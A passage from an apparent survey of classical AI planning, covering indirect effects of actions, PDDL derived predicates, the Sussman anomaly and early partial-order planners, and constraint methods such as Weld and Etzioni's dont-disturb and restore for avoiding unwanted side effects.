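where Cn(X) is the set of all basic facts, positive or negative, that one can derive from X with ordinary logic and the causal rules. In other words, every fact in the new state must have survived from the old one, be a direct effect or follow by a rule.

For the suitcase, S = {¬up1, up2, ¬open} and E = {up1}. The candidate {up1, up2, open} shares only up2 with S. The rule derives open from up1 and up2, which completes the candidate, so it passes. The candidate {up1, ¬up2, ¬open} shares only ¬open with S. The rule doesn't derive ¬up2 from up1 and ¬open, so the candidate fails. McCain and Turner prove that the same equation gives exactly Winslett's results when ordinary formulas replace the rules, so the two approaches differ only because the rules have a direction.

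Thielscher's causal relationships are closer to a simulation. Each has the form "ε causes ρ if Φ", such as "up1 causes open if up2". A program uses them as follows:

1. It applies the direct effects and records them. The resulting state may break a law.
2. It looks for a relationship whose cause is on record, whose condition is true and whose result is not yet true. It makes the result true and adds it to the record.
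3. It repeats this until the state obeys all the laws.

Raising latch 1 first gives the state {up1, up2, ¬open}, with up1 recorded as an effect. The relationship above then applies and opens the suitcase. The record is needed because different actions can lead to the same intermediate state. Suppose a spring joins two switches so that only one can be closed at a time. Closing either switch while the other is closed gives a state with both closed, and only the record shows which one should spring open.

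A program can generate these relationships from the laws and a list of which fluents can directly influence which others, so the modeller doesn't have to write them by hand. For the suitcase, the list contains (up1, open) and (up2, open) but not (up1, up2), so the program never generates a relationship that lets one latch move the other.

### Where the causal accounts disagree

Lin and Soutchanski (2011), in *Causal Theories of Actions Revisited*, observe that the causal accounts generally agree unless the rules form a cycle. For example, two meshed gears form a cycle because turning either one turns the other. A theory has to rule out the possibility that the gears start turning by themselves.

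Thielscher gives a case without a cycle in which the accounts still differ. It is a variant of the relay circuit with a light detector that stays triggered once it registers any light. In this variant, the lamp is on when switches 1 and 2 are closed, and the relay is active when switches 1 and 3 are closed. As before, an active relay pulls switch 2 open. Switches 2 and 3 start closed and switch 1 starts open. Someone then closes switch 1.

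The relay opens switch 2, so the lamp ends up off. But the lamp may have flashed just before switch 2 opened, and then the detector will have registered the flash. Thielscher's method finds both outcomes. If the program applies the relay's relationships first, the lamp never comes on. If it lights the lamp first, it can trigger the detector before the relay opens switch 2 and the lamp goes out.

McCain and Turner's equation allows only the outcome in which the detector registers nothing. In the other outcome, the facts that persist from the old state are that switch 3 is closed and the lamp is off. Together with the closing of switch 1, these facts imply that the relay is active and switch 2 is open, but not that the detector is triggered. Lin's version should give the same answer, because its causal laws refer to the situation after the action, when the lamp is off.

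Thielscher's answer seems safer for a planner that is supposed to avoid side effects. If the detector is wired to an alarm, the planner should account for the possibility that the alarm goes off. This answer also produces some false warnings, because the program lists the triggered detector as possible even if the real relay is fast enough to prevent a flash. McCain and Turner could reply that the flash should be a separate step in time, but then the modeller has to foresee it.

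Thielscher also proved that causal relationships can reproduce every result that McCain and Turner's rules allow, provided no rule has an "or" in its conclusion. Herzig and Varzinczak, in *An assessment of actions with indeterminate and indirect effects in some causal approaches*, found that the main approaches tying causation to fluents all fail when actions have both uncertain and indirect effects. They propose recording which actions a fluent depends on, so that an action can permit a change without forcing it.

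### When a law prevents an action

The qualification problem is that nobody can list all of an action's preconditions. Even when its stated preconditions hold, the push action fails if someone has nailed the box to the floor, if the robot's battery is flat or if a cable has caught on a wheel. A planner normally assumes that the preconditions in its model are the only ones, so its plan can fail for a reason that isn't in the model.

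Some unlisted preconditions follow from laws, so a program must decide whether a law produces an indirect effect or rules out the action. In McCain and Turner's example, an emperor allows at most one of two blocks to be yellow. Block 2 is already yellow, and someone wants to paint block 1 yellow. If a program treats the decree like the suitcase law, it predicts that painting block 1 will make block 2 stop being yellow. It should instead conclude that nobody can paint block 1 yellow while block 2 is yellow. McCain and Turner get this conclusion with a rule that derives a contradiction when both blocks are yellow, which leaves the action with no possible result.

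Sometimes the same law has to produce an indirect effect in one case and rule out an action in another. In another of Thielscher's examples, a turkey standing on an open trapdoor cannot be alive. Opening the trapdoor beneath the turkey therefore kills it. But the turkey is too wary to walk onto a trapdoor that is already open, so the law then makes it impossible to lure the turkey there. Thielscher's list of influences can express this difference by specifying that the trapdoor can affect whether the turkey is alive but the turkey's position cannot. McCain and Turner would write the same rule for both cases and so cannot distinguish them.

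### Indirect effects in working planners

Planners mostly use simpler tools. One is the conditional effect, which PDDL writes with the word "when":

```
(:action raise-latch1
  :effect (and (up latch1)
               (when (up latch2) (suitcase-open))))
```

This also avoids the 2,048 descriptions for the switch with ten circuits, because one action can have a separate conditional effect for each bulb. But the modeller has to repeat the suitcase's behaviour in every action that can raise a latch. Chains of effects are also awkward to model, because a planner checks each condition in the state before the action, so one conditional effect cannot trigger another within the same action. If a cup on the box contains a spoon, the push action needs one conditional effect for objects on the box and another for objects inside those objects.

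Lin's 2003 system derives indirect effects automatically. The modeller writes direct effects and causal rules, for example that a package inside a truck is wherever the truck is. The system then compiles them into successor state axioms and STRIPS-like actions that include the indirect effects. It has to compile them separately for every combination of named objects, which limits the size of the problems it can handle.

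The other tool is the derived predicate, a fact that the planner works out from other facts in each state. Thiébaux, Hoffmann and Nebel (2005), in *In Defense of PDDL Axioms*, gave a precise meaning to these predicates and to the rules that define them, which planning researchers call axioms. Early PDDL had included them, but version 2.1 dropped them, partly because the conditions under which they gave a unique answer were unclear. They returned in version 2.2, for the 2004 planning competition. For the cup and the spoon, one could write:

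```
(:derived (located ?x ?p)
  (or (at ?x ?p)
      (exists (?y) (and (on ?x ?y) (located ?y ?p)))))
```

An axiom can state that a thing is located at a place if it stands there itself or rests on something located there. Pushing the box changes only the box's own "at" fact. The planner then applies the axiom repeatedly until it yields nothing new, which gives the cup and the spoon new locations. Anything the planner cannot derive counts as false. Axioms cannot move the suitcase's latches, because they can only derive facts such as "the suitcase is open" and can never alter the basic facts that actions change.

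The drawback is that a derived predicate depends only on the current state. If a modeller derived "the rug is dirty" from "the box is on the rug", the rug would become clean again as soon as the box moved off it. Lasting damage has to be a basic fact, so the modeller needs conditional effects again. Thiébaux and colleagues acknowledge that the strict division between basic and derived facts is somewhat restrictive, and that the theories of action discussed above allow a fact to be both.

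### What it costs to remove derived predicates

Many planners could not handle derived predicates, so some researchers preferred compilation, which means rewriting a problem so that an existing planner can solve it. This is easy to get wrong. In 1997 Gazen and Knoblock turned each axiom into an extra action that derives the fact, but Thiébaux and colleagues point out that the planner can leave this action out. Suppose an action makes *a* true, an axiom derives *b* from *a*, and the goal is to have *a* without *b*. No plan can achieve this, but the compiled problem can be solved by taking the action and never deriving *b*. In the same way, a planner told to move the box without moving the cup could appear to succeed by skipping the step that updates the cup's location.

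Thiébaux and colleagues devised a correct compilation that makes the planner recompute the derived facts whenever it needs them. The problem description grows only moderately, but in the worst case the extra steps make plans exponentially longer. They then proved that, unless the complexity classes EXPTIME and PSPACE are equal, every compilation must, for some problems, make either the problem description or the shortest plan grow faster than any polynomial. EXPTIME contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, and PSPACE those it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Complexity theorists generally expect the two to differ.

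The proof compares how hard it is to decide whether short plans exist with and without axioms. With axioms, even deciding whether a one-step plan exists is as hard as any problem in EXPTIME, because the axioms can carry out a very long computation within a single state. Without axioms, deciding whether a plan of polynomial length exists is no harder than the problems in PSPACE. A compilation that removed axioms while keeping both descriptions and plans small would reduce the first problem to the second.

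The result depends on recursion, where a predicate appears in its own definition, as "located" does above. Axioms without recursion can be compiled away without increasing plan length. Compiling the suitcase example would therefore add very little overhead, but the problem can arise in domains such as stacks of objects and electricity networks.

Thiébaux and colleagues also compared the two approaches by extending a planner called FF to handle axioms directly and running it against the original FF on compiled problems. The extended planner was significantly faster on five of six groups of block-stacking problems. Plans for the compiled problems were also typically at least ten times as long. Another reason to keep axioms, which Ivankovic and Haslum give in *Optimal Planning with Axioms*, is that they remove unnecessary choices from the planner's search. At the time, however, few planners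 that guarantee an optimal plan supported axioms.

### Laws that nobody wrote down

All of these methods derive only the indirect effects that follow from laws somebody has written. Thielscher concedes in a footnote that one can't expect a program to find an effect if nothing in its domain description hints at it.

A forgotten influence is easier to notice than a forgotten law. Suppose the modeller writes the suitcase law but forgets to specify in Thielscher's program that the latches influence the suitcase. Raising latch 1 then breaks the law, and the program has no relationship with which to repair the state, so it treats the action as impossible. The modeller will discover the mistake as soon as somebody raises the latch. If the modeller forgets the law itself, the program predicts that both latches will be up and the suitcase will stay closed. As with the forgotten effect on the rug,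 this prediction contradicts nothing in the model, so no error appears.

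## How early planners stopped steps from undoing each other

One step of a plan may delete a fact that another step needs. For example, if the robot drives to its charger before picking up the box, it has to go back. Researchers worked on this problem for about twenty years, mostly in the blocks world, a toy domain where a robot hand stacks blocks on a table. Their methods protect certain facts from change, which raises the question of whether they would also protect a rug.

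### The Sussman anomaly

Block C stands on block A, and A and B stand on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. The hand can move only one block at a time, and only a block with nothing on top of it:

```
move(x, y, z)      take x off y and put it on z
  precondition:  on(x, y), clear(x), clear(z)
  delete:        on(x, y), clear(z)
  add:           on(x, z), clear(y)
```

The table always has room, so "clear" applies only to blocks. The initial state is {on(C, A), on(A, table), on(B, table), clear(B), clear(C)} and the goal is {on(A, B), on(B, C)}.

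Suppose the planner starts with on(A, B):

1. It moves C to the table, which clears A.
2. It moves A onto B, which achieves the subgoal.
3. To put B on C, it must first clear B. It therefore takes A off B and undoes the subgoal.

Suppose it starts with on(B, C) instead:

1. It moves B onto C, which achieves the subgoal. C is still standing on A.
2. To put A on B, it must first clear A, which is now under both other blocks. It therefore takes B off C and undoes the subgoal.

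A planner that redoes what it has undone can still reach the goal, but it needs five moves if it starts with on(A, B). The shortest plan takes three: C to the table, B onto C, then A onto B. The first and last moves serve on(A, B) and the middle one serves on(B, C), so a planner that completes one subgoal before starting the other cannot find this plan.

The Sussman anomaly is named after Gerald Sussman, whose program could not solve it cleanly, but *Planning for Conjunctive Goals* (Chapman, 1985) credits the problem to Allen Brown.

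### Debugging a plan

The program HACKER, which Sussman (1973) presented in *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition*, treated planning as programming. It kept a library of procedures for different types of problem, and when none applied, it wrote a new one and repaired it if it failed.

Sussman's *Progress Report* (1973), written before HACKER's debugging part existed, explains how the program would repair a procedure for building the same tower, A on B on C, with no block in the way. The first version of the procedure puts A on B and marks on(A, B) as protected. It then tries to put B on C, which requires taking A off B, so it stops with the message "PROTECTION VIOLATION". HACKER would find that every way of clearing B breaks the protection, and would rewrite the procedure to put B on C first.

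Chapman lists four types of bug that HACKER recognised:

- "Prerequisite Missing" means that nothing supplies a fact a step needs. HACKER adds a step that does.
- "Prerequisite Clobbers Brother Goal" means that preparing for one goal undoes another, as in the tower. HACKER changes the order.
- "Prerequisite Conflict Brothers" means that two steps each undo what the other needs. HACKER looks for a single step that can do the work of both.
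- "Strategy Conflict Brothers" means that one way of pursuing a goal spoils the conditions for another way of pursuing it. HACKER again changes the order.

Planning researchers still use "clobber" for deleting a fact that another step needs.

When HACKER reordered a plan, it moved all the steps for a goal together. In the Sussman anomaly, this allows only two orders, and both fail. Sussman found the three-move plan by moving a single step, but regarded this as a "hack". HACKER's plans were programs made of subroutines, and moving the step meant taking a line out of one subroutine and putting it into another.

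### Goal regression

Richard Waldinger's planner found room for a new goal by working backwards through the plan it already had. It used regression, which computes what must be true before an action for a goal to be true after it. For a goal G and a STRIPS action a:

regress(G, a) = Pre(a) ∪ (G \ Add(a))

For a goal to be true after an action, the action's preconditions must hold beforehand, and so must every goal fact that the action doesn't add. If the action deletes a goal fact without adding it back, the regression is undefined, because the goal can't be true after that action, whatever was true before it.

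For the anomaly, we can regress the goal over the three moves of the best plan, starting with the last:

| Regress over | What must be true before it |
|---|---|
| A onto B | on(A, table), clear(A), clear(B), on(B, C) |
| B onto C | on(A, table), on(B, table), clear(A), clear(B), clear(C) |
| C to the table | on(C, A), on(A, table), on(B, table), clear(B), clear(C) |

The last row is the initial state, so the plan works. If B's move came last instead, the first regression would require both clear(B) and on(A, B), which no arrangement of the blocks can satisfy.

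Waldinger's planner could start from the plan for on(A, B), which moves C to the table and then A onto B. Moving B onto C at the end would undo on(A, B), so the planner regresses on(B, C) over A's move. That move neither adds nor deletes on(B, C), so B only needs to be on C before A moves. The planner can then insert B's move between the other two.

Regression also works for actions with conditional effects, because the right-hand side of Reiter's successor state axiom gives the condition that must hold beforehand. For example, for the suitcase to be open after someone raises latch 1, it must already have been open or latch 2 must have been up. Some of the compilations described later for reducing side effects use regression this way.

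### Leaving the order open

HACKER and Waldinger's planner always kept the steps in a definite order, so they often had to revise that order. *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans* (Sacerdoti, 1975) proposed representing a plan as a partial order, which fixes the order of only some steps. Sacerdoti's planner, NOAH, expanded each goal into its own branch and then ran procedures called critics, which looked for conflicts between branches.

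In the anomaly, one branch puts A on B and the other puts B on C. Putting A on B deletes clear(B), a precondition for moving B in the other branch, so B must move first. Putting B on C deletes clear(C), a precondition for taking C off A, so C must move before B. Together, these constraints give the three-move plan, so NOAH never has to guess an order and retract it.

Austin Tate tried to correct two weaknesses of NOAH in a planner called NONLIN. A planner can usually resolve a conflict by putting the offending step either before the step that supplies the fact or after the step that uses it. In *Generating Project Networks*, Tate (1977) points out that NOAH always chose in one particular way and could not reverse its choice, so it could not solve some simple block problems. NONLIN considered both orders and kept the alternative in case the first one failed.

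NOAH also protected too many effects. When it added a step to achieve a goal, it preserved all of that step's effects until the goal was needed, including effects that no later step used. Tate (1983) says in *The Less Obvious Side of NONLIN* that this kept NOAH from solving many solvable problems, especially in realistic domains where actions have many effects.

NONLIN instead kept a table, called the goal structure, that recorded which steps needed which facts and which steps could supply them. In a house-building example, step 6 needs the scaffolding to be up and step 4 puts it up. No step may take the scaffolding down between steps 4 and 6, but after step 6 any step may. If an effect was not in the table, NONLIN let other steps undo it. Tate describes the planner as "conveniently ignoring unimportant side effects", meaning effects that no step in the plan depends on.

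This made NONLIN a better planner but no better at avoiding side effects, because an effect can be unimportant in Tate's sense even if people mind it. A dirty rug is one example.

### A test for whether a fact will hold

Chapman wanted a planner to use as a component of another program and tried to copy NOAH. After reading Sacerdoti's work four times and writing three misconceived implementations, Chapman had a planner that worked, "but no idea why". Trying to understand it led Chapman to develop TWEAK, a simpler planner with a proof that it was correct, and to publish a journal article on it in 1987.

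A partially ordered plan may allow a huge number of complete orders, so a planner cannot check them all. Chapman's modal truth criterion gives a shortcut. A fact p is certain to be true at a point s in the plan exactly when two conditions hold:

1. Some step that must come before s makes p true, or p is true initially and s is any later point.
2. For every step C that could come before s and could make p false, there is a step W that must come between C and s and that makes p true whenever C makes it false.

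Chapman calls a step that undoes a condition needed later a clobberer, and a step that restores the condition in time a white knight. If a robot dirties a rug by pushing something across it, then vacuums the rug before anyone inspects it, the push is the clobberer and the vacuuming is the white knight.

The word "could" is there because a planner may also leave the objects in a step undecided. Suppose a plan vacuums rug 1, pushes a box over some rug x, which dirties it, and then vacuums rug x. Rug 1 ends up clean whichever rug x is. If x is rug 1, the last step cleans it, and if x is a different rug, the push doesn't dirty rug 1.

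Checking the criterion takes time roughly proportional to the cube of the number of steps. TWEAK also uses the criterion to repair plans, because each part of it corresponds to a change the planner can make, such as adding a step or setting the order of two steps. Chapman proved that any plan TWEAK returns is correct, and that if it reports failure or runs forever, no plan exists. *On the Nature of Modal Truth Criteria in Planning* later confirmed his criterion for what is certain to be true but showed that his matching criterion for what is possibly true was wrong.

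Chapman called TWEAK "almost useless as a real-world planner" because its actions could not have conditional or indirect effects. He illustrated the difficulty with an example from David McAllester. Block D has room for two more blocks, and a plan contains three steps, in no fixed order, that put A, B and C on D. Each step needs a free space, and any two of them fill D, so the third fails. A program that checks clobberers one at a time misses this problem because no single step takes both spaces.

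To catch such cases, a program would have to check combinations of steps, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. Chapman proved that when an action's effects can depend on the state before it or follow indirectly, deciding whether a fact is certain to hold in a partially ordered plan is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Chapman took this to suggest that efficient general-purpose planning with such actions is impossible.

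That conclusion was too pessimistic. Chapman's theorem is about checking any possible plan, but a planner checks only plans it has built itself. It can keep adding constraints until each fact the plan relies on is easy to verify. The planner therefore never has to solve Chapman's problem in its general form, though the search for a good plan may still take a very long time.

### Causal links and threats

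Two planners from the early 1990s, David McAllester and David Rosenblitt's SNLP and Scott Penberthy and Daniel Weld's UCPOP, used causal links, an idea that goes back to NONLIN's goal structure. UCPOP also handled conditional effects. A causal link (p, Q, c) records that step p supplies fact Q to step c. A step t threatens this link if t could delete Q and the ordering constraints allow t to come between p and c.

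*Basic POCL Planning Algorithm* describes a plan of this kind as a set of actions, a set of causal links, a set of ordering constraints and a set of constraints on the actions' parameters. The planner begins with two dummy steps. "Start" has the initial state as its effects, and "end" has the goal as its preconditions. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Choose an open condition, meaning a precondition that no causal link supplies yet. If there are none left and no threats remain, return the plan.
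2. Choose a step that adds the condition, either one already in the plan or a new one. Order it before the step that needs the condition and record the causal link. The preconditions of a new step become open conditions.
3. Look for threats, by comparing any new link with every step and any new step with every link.
4. Resolve each threat. If this is impossible, go back and make a different choice.
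5. Return to step 1.

Three of the four standard ways to resolve a threat are demotion, promotion and separation. Demotion puts the threatening step before the step that supplies the fact, and promotion puts it after the step that uses the fact. If the planner hasn't yet decided which objects the threatening step involves, it can use separation, which rules out the choices that would cause the conflict. For instance, if a push to an undecided spot y makes y dirty, and R has to stay clean, the planner can require that y is not R.

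Confrontation applies to conditional effects. *Resolving Threats to Unsafe Links* describes it as preventing an effect by making sure its condition cannot hold. For example, if a push dirties the rug only when the box is muddy, the planner can add "the box is not muddy" as a precondition of that push, and then perhaps insert a step that wipes the box.

Here is how the algorithm can solve the Sussman anomaly if it makes good choices:

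| Open condition | Supplied by | Threat | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| on(B, C), for the end | new step: B onto C | none | |
| clear(B), for moving B | start | none | |
| on(A, B), for the end | new step: A onto B | A's move could delete clear(B) before B moves | promotion: A moves after B |
| clear(A), for moving A | new step: C to the table | none | |
| clear(C), for moving C | start | B's move could delete clear(C) before C moves | promotion: B moves after C |

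Demotion is impossible in both cases, because nothing can come before the start. The start also supplies all the remaining conditions, and no further threats arise. The two promotions leave only one order, the three-move plan.

### What a causal link protects

A causal link protects one fact from the time one step supplies it until another step uses it. Outside that interval, any step may delete the fact unless another link protects it. In the finished plan for the anomaly, each of the five facts in the initial state has a causal link, yet all five are false at the end.

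In the corrected model of the box example, push(L1, R) deletes rug-clean, but the goal is still {box-at(L2)}. The planner can achieve this goal with push(R, L2), which requires the robot and the box to be at R. It meets both conditions with push(L1, R), which requires the robot and the box to be at L1, where they start. The only other preconditions are the fixed facts about which spots are adjacent.

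All the links concern the positions of the robot and the box or those fixed facts. None of them involves rug-clean, so deleting rug-clean threatens no link and the planner returns the direct route. NOAH's broader protection would not have helped either, because it covered only the effects of steps NOAH had added, and the rug was clean before the plan began.

If someone adds rug-clean to the goal, the planner can create a link for it from the start to the end of the plan. The push onto the rug threatens that link. The planner cannot move the push before the start or after the end, and the push's effect is unconditional, so the planner has to abandon this route and can then find the detour.

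If the robot can also vacuum, the planner can supply rug-clean from a vacuuming step near the end and use demotion to order the push before it. The rug is dirty between the two steps, which the planner allows because no link protects rug-clean during that time. An owner who wants the rug to stay clean throughout therefore needs something stronger than a goal, such as the safety constraints that Weld and Oren Etzioni later added to UCPOP.

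All of this works only if the planner knows which facts each step deletes, and in the original model of the rug it didn't. The philosopher Pollock makes a related objection to SNLP and UCPOP. They require the planner to compute the threats, and he argues that an autonomous agent in a complex environment may not be able to do so.

### Why other planners took over

In the mid-1990s, a planner called Graphplan proved much faster than SNLP and UCPOP, often by orders of magnitude. Planners that search forwards through complete states, such as FF, then became the usual choice. They can detect clobbering without causal links, because they apply each action and can check which facts are no longer true. Three blocks have only 13 possible arrangements, so such a search solves the Sussman anomaly almost immediately.

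Larger problems have too many states to search exhaustively, so forward-search planners estimate how far each state is from the goal. FF does this by solving a simplified problem in which actions never delete anything. The estimate therefore ignores clobbering, but the search still applies the real actions. Good estimates are harder to make for a partially ordered plan, because it doesn't determine a single current state. Forward search doesn't protect the rug any more than causal links do.

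Causal links remain useful when a program needs to know why a step is in the plan. Researchers use them in hierarchical planning, which breaks large tasks into smaller ones, and in story generation, where they connect a character's action to the later events it makes possible. Tate also expected goal structure to help monitor a plan during execution. If the links show that a later step needs the box to be at R, the robot can check that the box is still there and replan if someone has moved it. But a robot that checks only the facts in its links will not notice that it has dirtied the rug.

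## Forbidding changes by constraint

Causal links protect only the facts that a plan needs. In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) proposed giving UCPOP a list of conditions to respect whatever its goal. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm.

Their own examples are less dramatic. A construction robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway. A softbot, or software robot, is told to bring disk use below 90 per cent and deletes irreplaceable files that nobody has backed up.

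### Why they avoided a model of harm

One could give the agent a utility function, which assigns a number to every state of the world, and let it weigh harm against success. Weld and Etzioni rejected this mainly because it requires too much computation. A planner that only has to reach a goal can stop at the first plan that does so, while one that maximises utility may have to examine every plan to find the best.

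Weld and Etzioni also considered having the agent prove in a general temporal logic that each action is harmless, but such proofs are intractable. Engineers could instead build safe reactions into an agent that doesn't plan, but they would have to redo the work for every goal and for every user with a different idea of harm. Weld and Etzioni therefore settled for a simpler language, which can forbid a change but can't express that one change is worse than another.

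### dont-disturb

The constraint dont-disturb(C) forbids the agent to make C false. Let W₀ be the description of the initial state and Wⱼ the description after the plan's jth action. A plan satisfies the constraint if, for every j and every way θ of replacing the variables in C with objects,

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

where ⊨ means "entails". In words, every instance of C that is true at the start must still be true after each step. Under dont-disturb(rug-clean), the robot has to take the detour, even if it could vacuum afterwards.

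The agent doesn't have to repair existing violations. If C requires all of a user's files to be read-protected and one of them is already readable, the agent may leave that one alone, but it must not make any others readable. These constraints can never contradict each other, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all.

Someone who wants nothing about P to change can write both dont-disturb(P(x)) and dont-disturb(¬P(x)). Weld and Etzioni combine the two into a single constraint on P(x) ∧ ¬P(x), but under their definition this would forbid nothing, because a contradiction is never true in the initial state.

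To enforce the constraints, the planner compares each effect E of a new step with each constraint C before adding the step. A function called violation(E, C) returns the condition under which E would break C. For example, if the effect is ¬P and the constraint protects P ∨ Q, the function returns ¬Q. If it returns "false", there is no conflict. Otherwise the planner has four possible repairs:

- **Disavow:** if E was already true in the initial state, the planner can add the step anyway.
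- **Confront:** if E is a conditional effect, the planner adds a subgoal that keeps its condition false, just as it would for a threat to a causal link.
- **Evade:** the planner makes sure that the condition returned by the function will be false after the step. It uses regression to work out what this requires beforehand.
- **Refuse:** the planner gives up on the step and looks for another way to achieve the subgoal.

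In the file example, the user wants to keep every file that isn't on a backup tape:

```
dont-disturb(written-to-tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))
```

The planner considers deleting paper.tex to free space. The effect is ¬isa(paper.tex, file), and the violation function returns ¬written-to-tape(paper.tex), so deleting the file breaks the constraint unless there is a copy on tape. The planner can't disavow the effect, because the file exists at the start, and it can't confront the effect, because deletion is unconditional. It must either evade the violation by copying the file to tape first or refuse to delete the file. If every way of freeing enough space would destroy a file without a backup, the softbot must refuse the user's request.

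Each comparison is fast, taking time proportional to the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. The total search time is harder to predict. Refusing steps leaves fewer options to explore, but the first safe plan may be much longer, and if no safe plan exists, the planner may never halt.

### restore

Often it is enough for an agent to clean up after itself. The constraint restore(C) applies only to the final state, Wₙ, and makes an exception for the goal, G:

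if W₀ ⊨ Cθ then (Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ)

With restore(compressed(f)), a softbot may uncompress old mail files to search them if it then compresses them again. With restore(rug-clean), the robot may push the box over the rug if it then vacuums.

Weld and Etzioni gave dont-disturb priority over the agent's goals because it covers conditions so hazardous that the agent should never cause them. They gave restore lower priority than the goals because they assumed that the user would want an order carried out even if the only way to do so left a file uncompressed.

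The planner enforces restore in two phases. It first finds a safe plan for the goal, ignoring tidiness. Then it adds a clean-up goal for each violation among the plan's effects and tries to extend the plan to achieve these goals. Cleaning up can make a new mess, such as crumbs that fall from a countertop onto a clean floor, so the planner checks the added steps too. It abandons any clean-up goal that it can't achieve. This is more lenient than the definition of restore, which allows a mess only when the goal itself contradicts C.

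This procedure can also leave a mess that another plan would have avoided. If the robot has no vacuum cleaner, the planner may choose the direct route in the first phase and then find no way to clean the rug in the second. It could reconsider the route, but in general that might mean searching every way of reaching the goal. Weld and Etzioni did not encounter this problem in the cases they investigated. They suggest that clean-up goals rarely interfere with each other and that most actions in kitchens and software are reversible, though the latter is less plausible for breaking a vase than for compressing a file.

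### Their assumptions and open problems

Weld and Etzioni make the usual assumptions of classical planning, including that the agent knows the initial state completely and that every action has predictable effects. They avoid the ramification problem by requiring each action's description to list all its effects, including indirect ones. As a result, dont-disturb(rug-clean) fails to protect the rug if the effects listed for the push action don't include dirt.

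They also left open how to handle resources that a task legitimately uses up. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, but the agent shouldn't break more than it needs. They suggest a further constraint, min-consume, but concede that finding the plan that consumes the least may require examining every plan, which they had set out to avoid.

Asimov's law also forbids harm through inaction. Weld and Etzioni consider adding an argument to each constraint that names whose actions it covers, so that an agent could clean up after Sam, or after everyone. But the agent doesn't know other people's goals, so it might undo something Sam wanted or tidy up while Sam was still working. It might also spend all its time looking for danger instead of doing useful work. Weld and Etzioni expect users would find such an agent extremely annoying.

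### Constraints on the whole course of a plan

In 2006 the planning language itself acquired similar constraints. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, describe an extension of PDDL in which a modeller can restrict the entire sequence of states that a plan passes through. These restrictions are called state trajectory constraints, and the main ones are:

| Constraint | What it requires |
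|---|---|
| always φ | φ is true in every state |
| sometime φ | φ is true in at least one state |
| at-most-once φ | φ is true during at most one unbroken stretch |
| sometime-before φ ψ | if φ is ever true, ψ was true in an earlier state |
| sometime-after φ ψ | whenever φ is true, ψ is true then or later |

A modeller can require, for example, that a fragile block never has anything on top of it. The constraint "always rug-clean" resembles dont-disturb(rug-clean), but it also requires the rug to be clean in the initial state. If the rug starts dirty, no plan can satisfy "always rug-clean", while dont-disturb(rug-clean) imposes no restriction.

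PDDL3 also has soft constraints, called preferences, which a plan may violate at a penalty. A preference for the trucks to be clean at the end of the plan works rather like restore, but with a weight that the planner can compare with other penalties. Suppose three preferences have penalties of 10, 5 and 1. A plan that violates the first and third has a total penalty of 11, so it is worse than one that violates the second and third, which has a total of 6. The weights can express trade-offs that Weld and Etzioni's language could not, but they also turn planning back into optimisation.

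Planners were slow to handle the hard constraints well. Gerevini and Saetti (2009), in *Deterministic Planning in the Fifth International Planning Competition*, list them among the problems still open after the 2006 contest. Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues (2021), in *On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away*, use regression to turn such constraints into ordinary preconditions. For "always φ", their program works out when an action would leave φ false and forbids the action in that case. If pushing a muddy box dirties the rug, then

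regress(¬rug-clean, push) = muddy ∨ ¬rug-clean

so push receives the extra precondition ¬muddy ∧ rug-clean. The effect is much like confrontation, but the program does the work once, before planning begins.

With this compilation, an ordinary planner solved 311 of 416 test problems, compared with 235 for the best of five rival approaches. It did worse in one domain, solving 22 problems to a rival's 58, because the program has to write out every action for every combination of objects before compiling.

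### Avoid conditions

*Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) studies the simplest such constraint, a condition φ that must be false in every state of the plan. A forward-search planner can enforce it by discarding any state in which φ is true. This method solved 271 of 573 solvable problems when any valid plan was acceptable. Three ways of compiling the condition into the problem solved only 43, 93 and 152, partly because rewriting a complicated condition can make it exponentially longer.

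A planner that discards forbidden states can still waste a lot of time. Suppose a robot enters a room whose only other exit leads over a forbidden rug, and the door locks behind it. The plan is already hopeless, but the planner may explore every arrangement of the room's furniture before rejecting it. Steinmetz and colleagues give the planner two ways to recognise such dead ends earlier.

Two methods let a planner discard states from which every plan would make the forbidden condition φ true. The first detects traps, which are sets of states that a plan can neither leave nor finish in without making φ true. The planner can compute traps in advance from small combinations of facts, or learn them from dead ends during the search. The second method groups similar states to make a simplified version of the problem. If every path from the current group to the goal passes through a group in which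 φ is always true, the planner can discard the current state. When a path through the groups does not work in the real problem, the planner splits a group to make the simplified version more accurate.

The best trap methods raised the number of solved problems only from 271 to 279. They helped much more with 290 problems that had no acceptable plan, raising the number of correct proofs of impossibility from 83 to 139. Steinmetz and colleagues designed many of these problems so that the avoid condition would matter, and three of their six adapted standard domains had no further doomed states to find. Proofs of impossibility are still useful for safety because they let a planner refuse a request instead of searching forever.

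### Asking before changing anything

The constraints described so far protect only what someone has listed. Zhang, Durfee and Singh reverse this default in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018). Their robot divides the features of its surroundings into free features, which it may change; locked features, which it may not; and unknown features, which it treats as locked until a person gives permission.

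The robot plans with an MDP and uses linear programming to find the best policy that never enters a state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value. This constraint is stricter than dont-disturb(rug-clean), because it also forbids cleaning a dirty rug without permission.

In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet. Two others require opening a door and moving a box, and a longer one requires only opening the door. The robot shouldn't ask about everything in the building, so it first works out which features could matter. It finds the best policy for different combinations of features held fixed and notes what each policy changes. None of these policies changes a third box or another door, so the robot has no reason to ask about them.

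If the robot may ask only one question, covering at most k features, it chooses the question with the smallest maximum regret. Let u(Q, C) be the value of the best safe policy after the robot asks about the features in Q, when C is the set of features that the person would allow it to change. The maximum regret of Q is the most that the robot could lose by not having asked a different question Q′ of the same size:

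MR(Q) = max over Q′ and C of [u(Q′, C) − u(Q, C)]

To see how this works, suppose the robot knows a safe route worth −10. The carpet route is worth −2, the route through the door past a moved box −4, and the route that needs only the door −7. The robot may ask about two features:

| Question | Worst case | Better question | Maximum regret |
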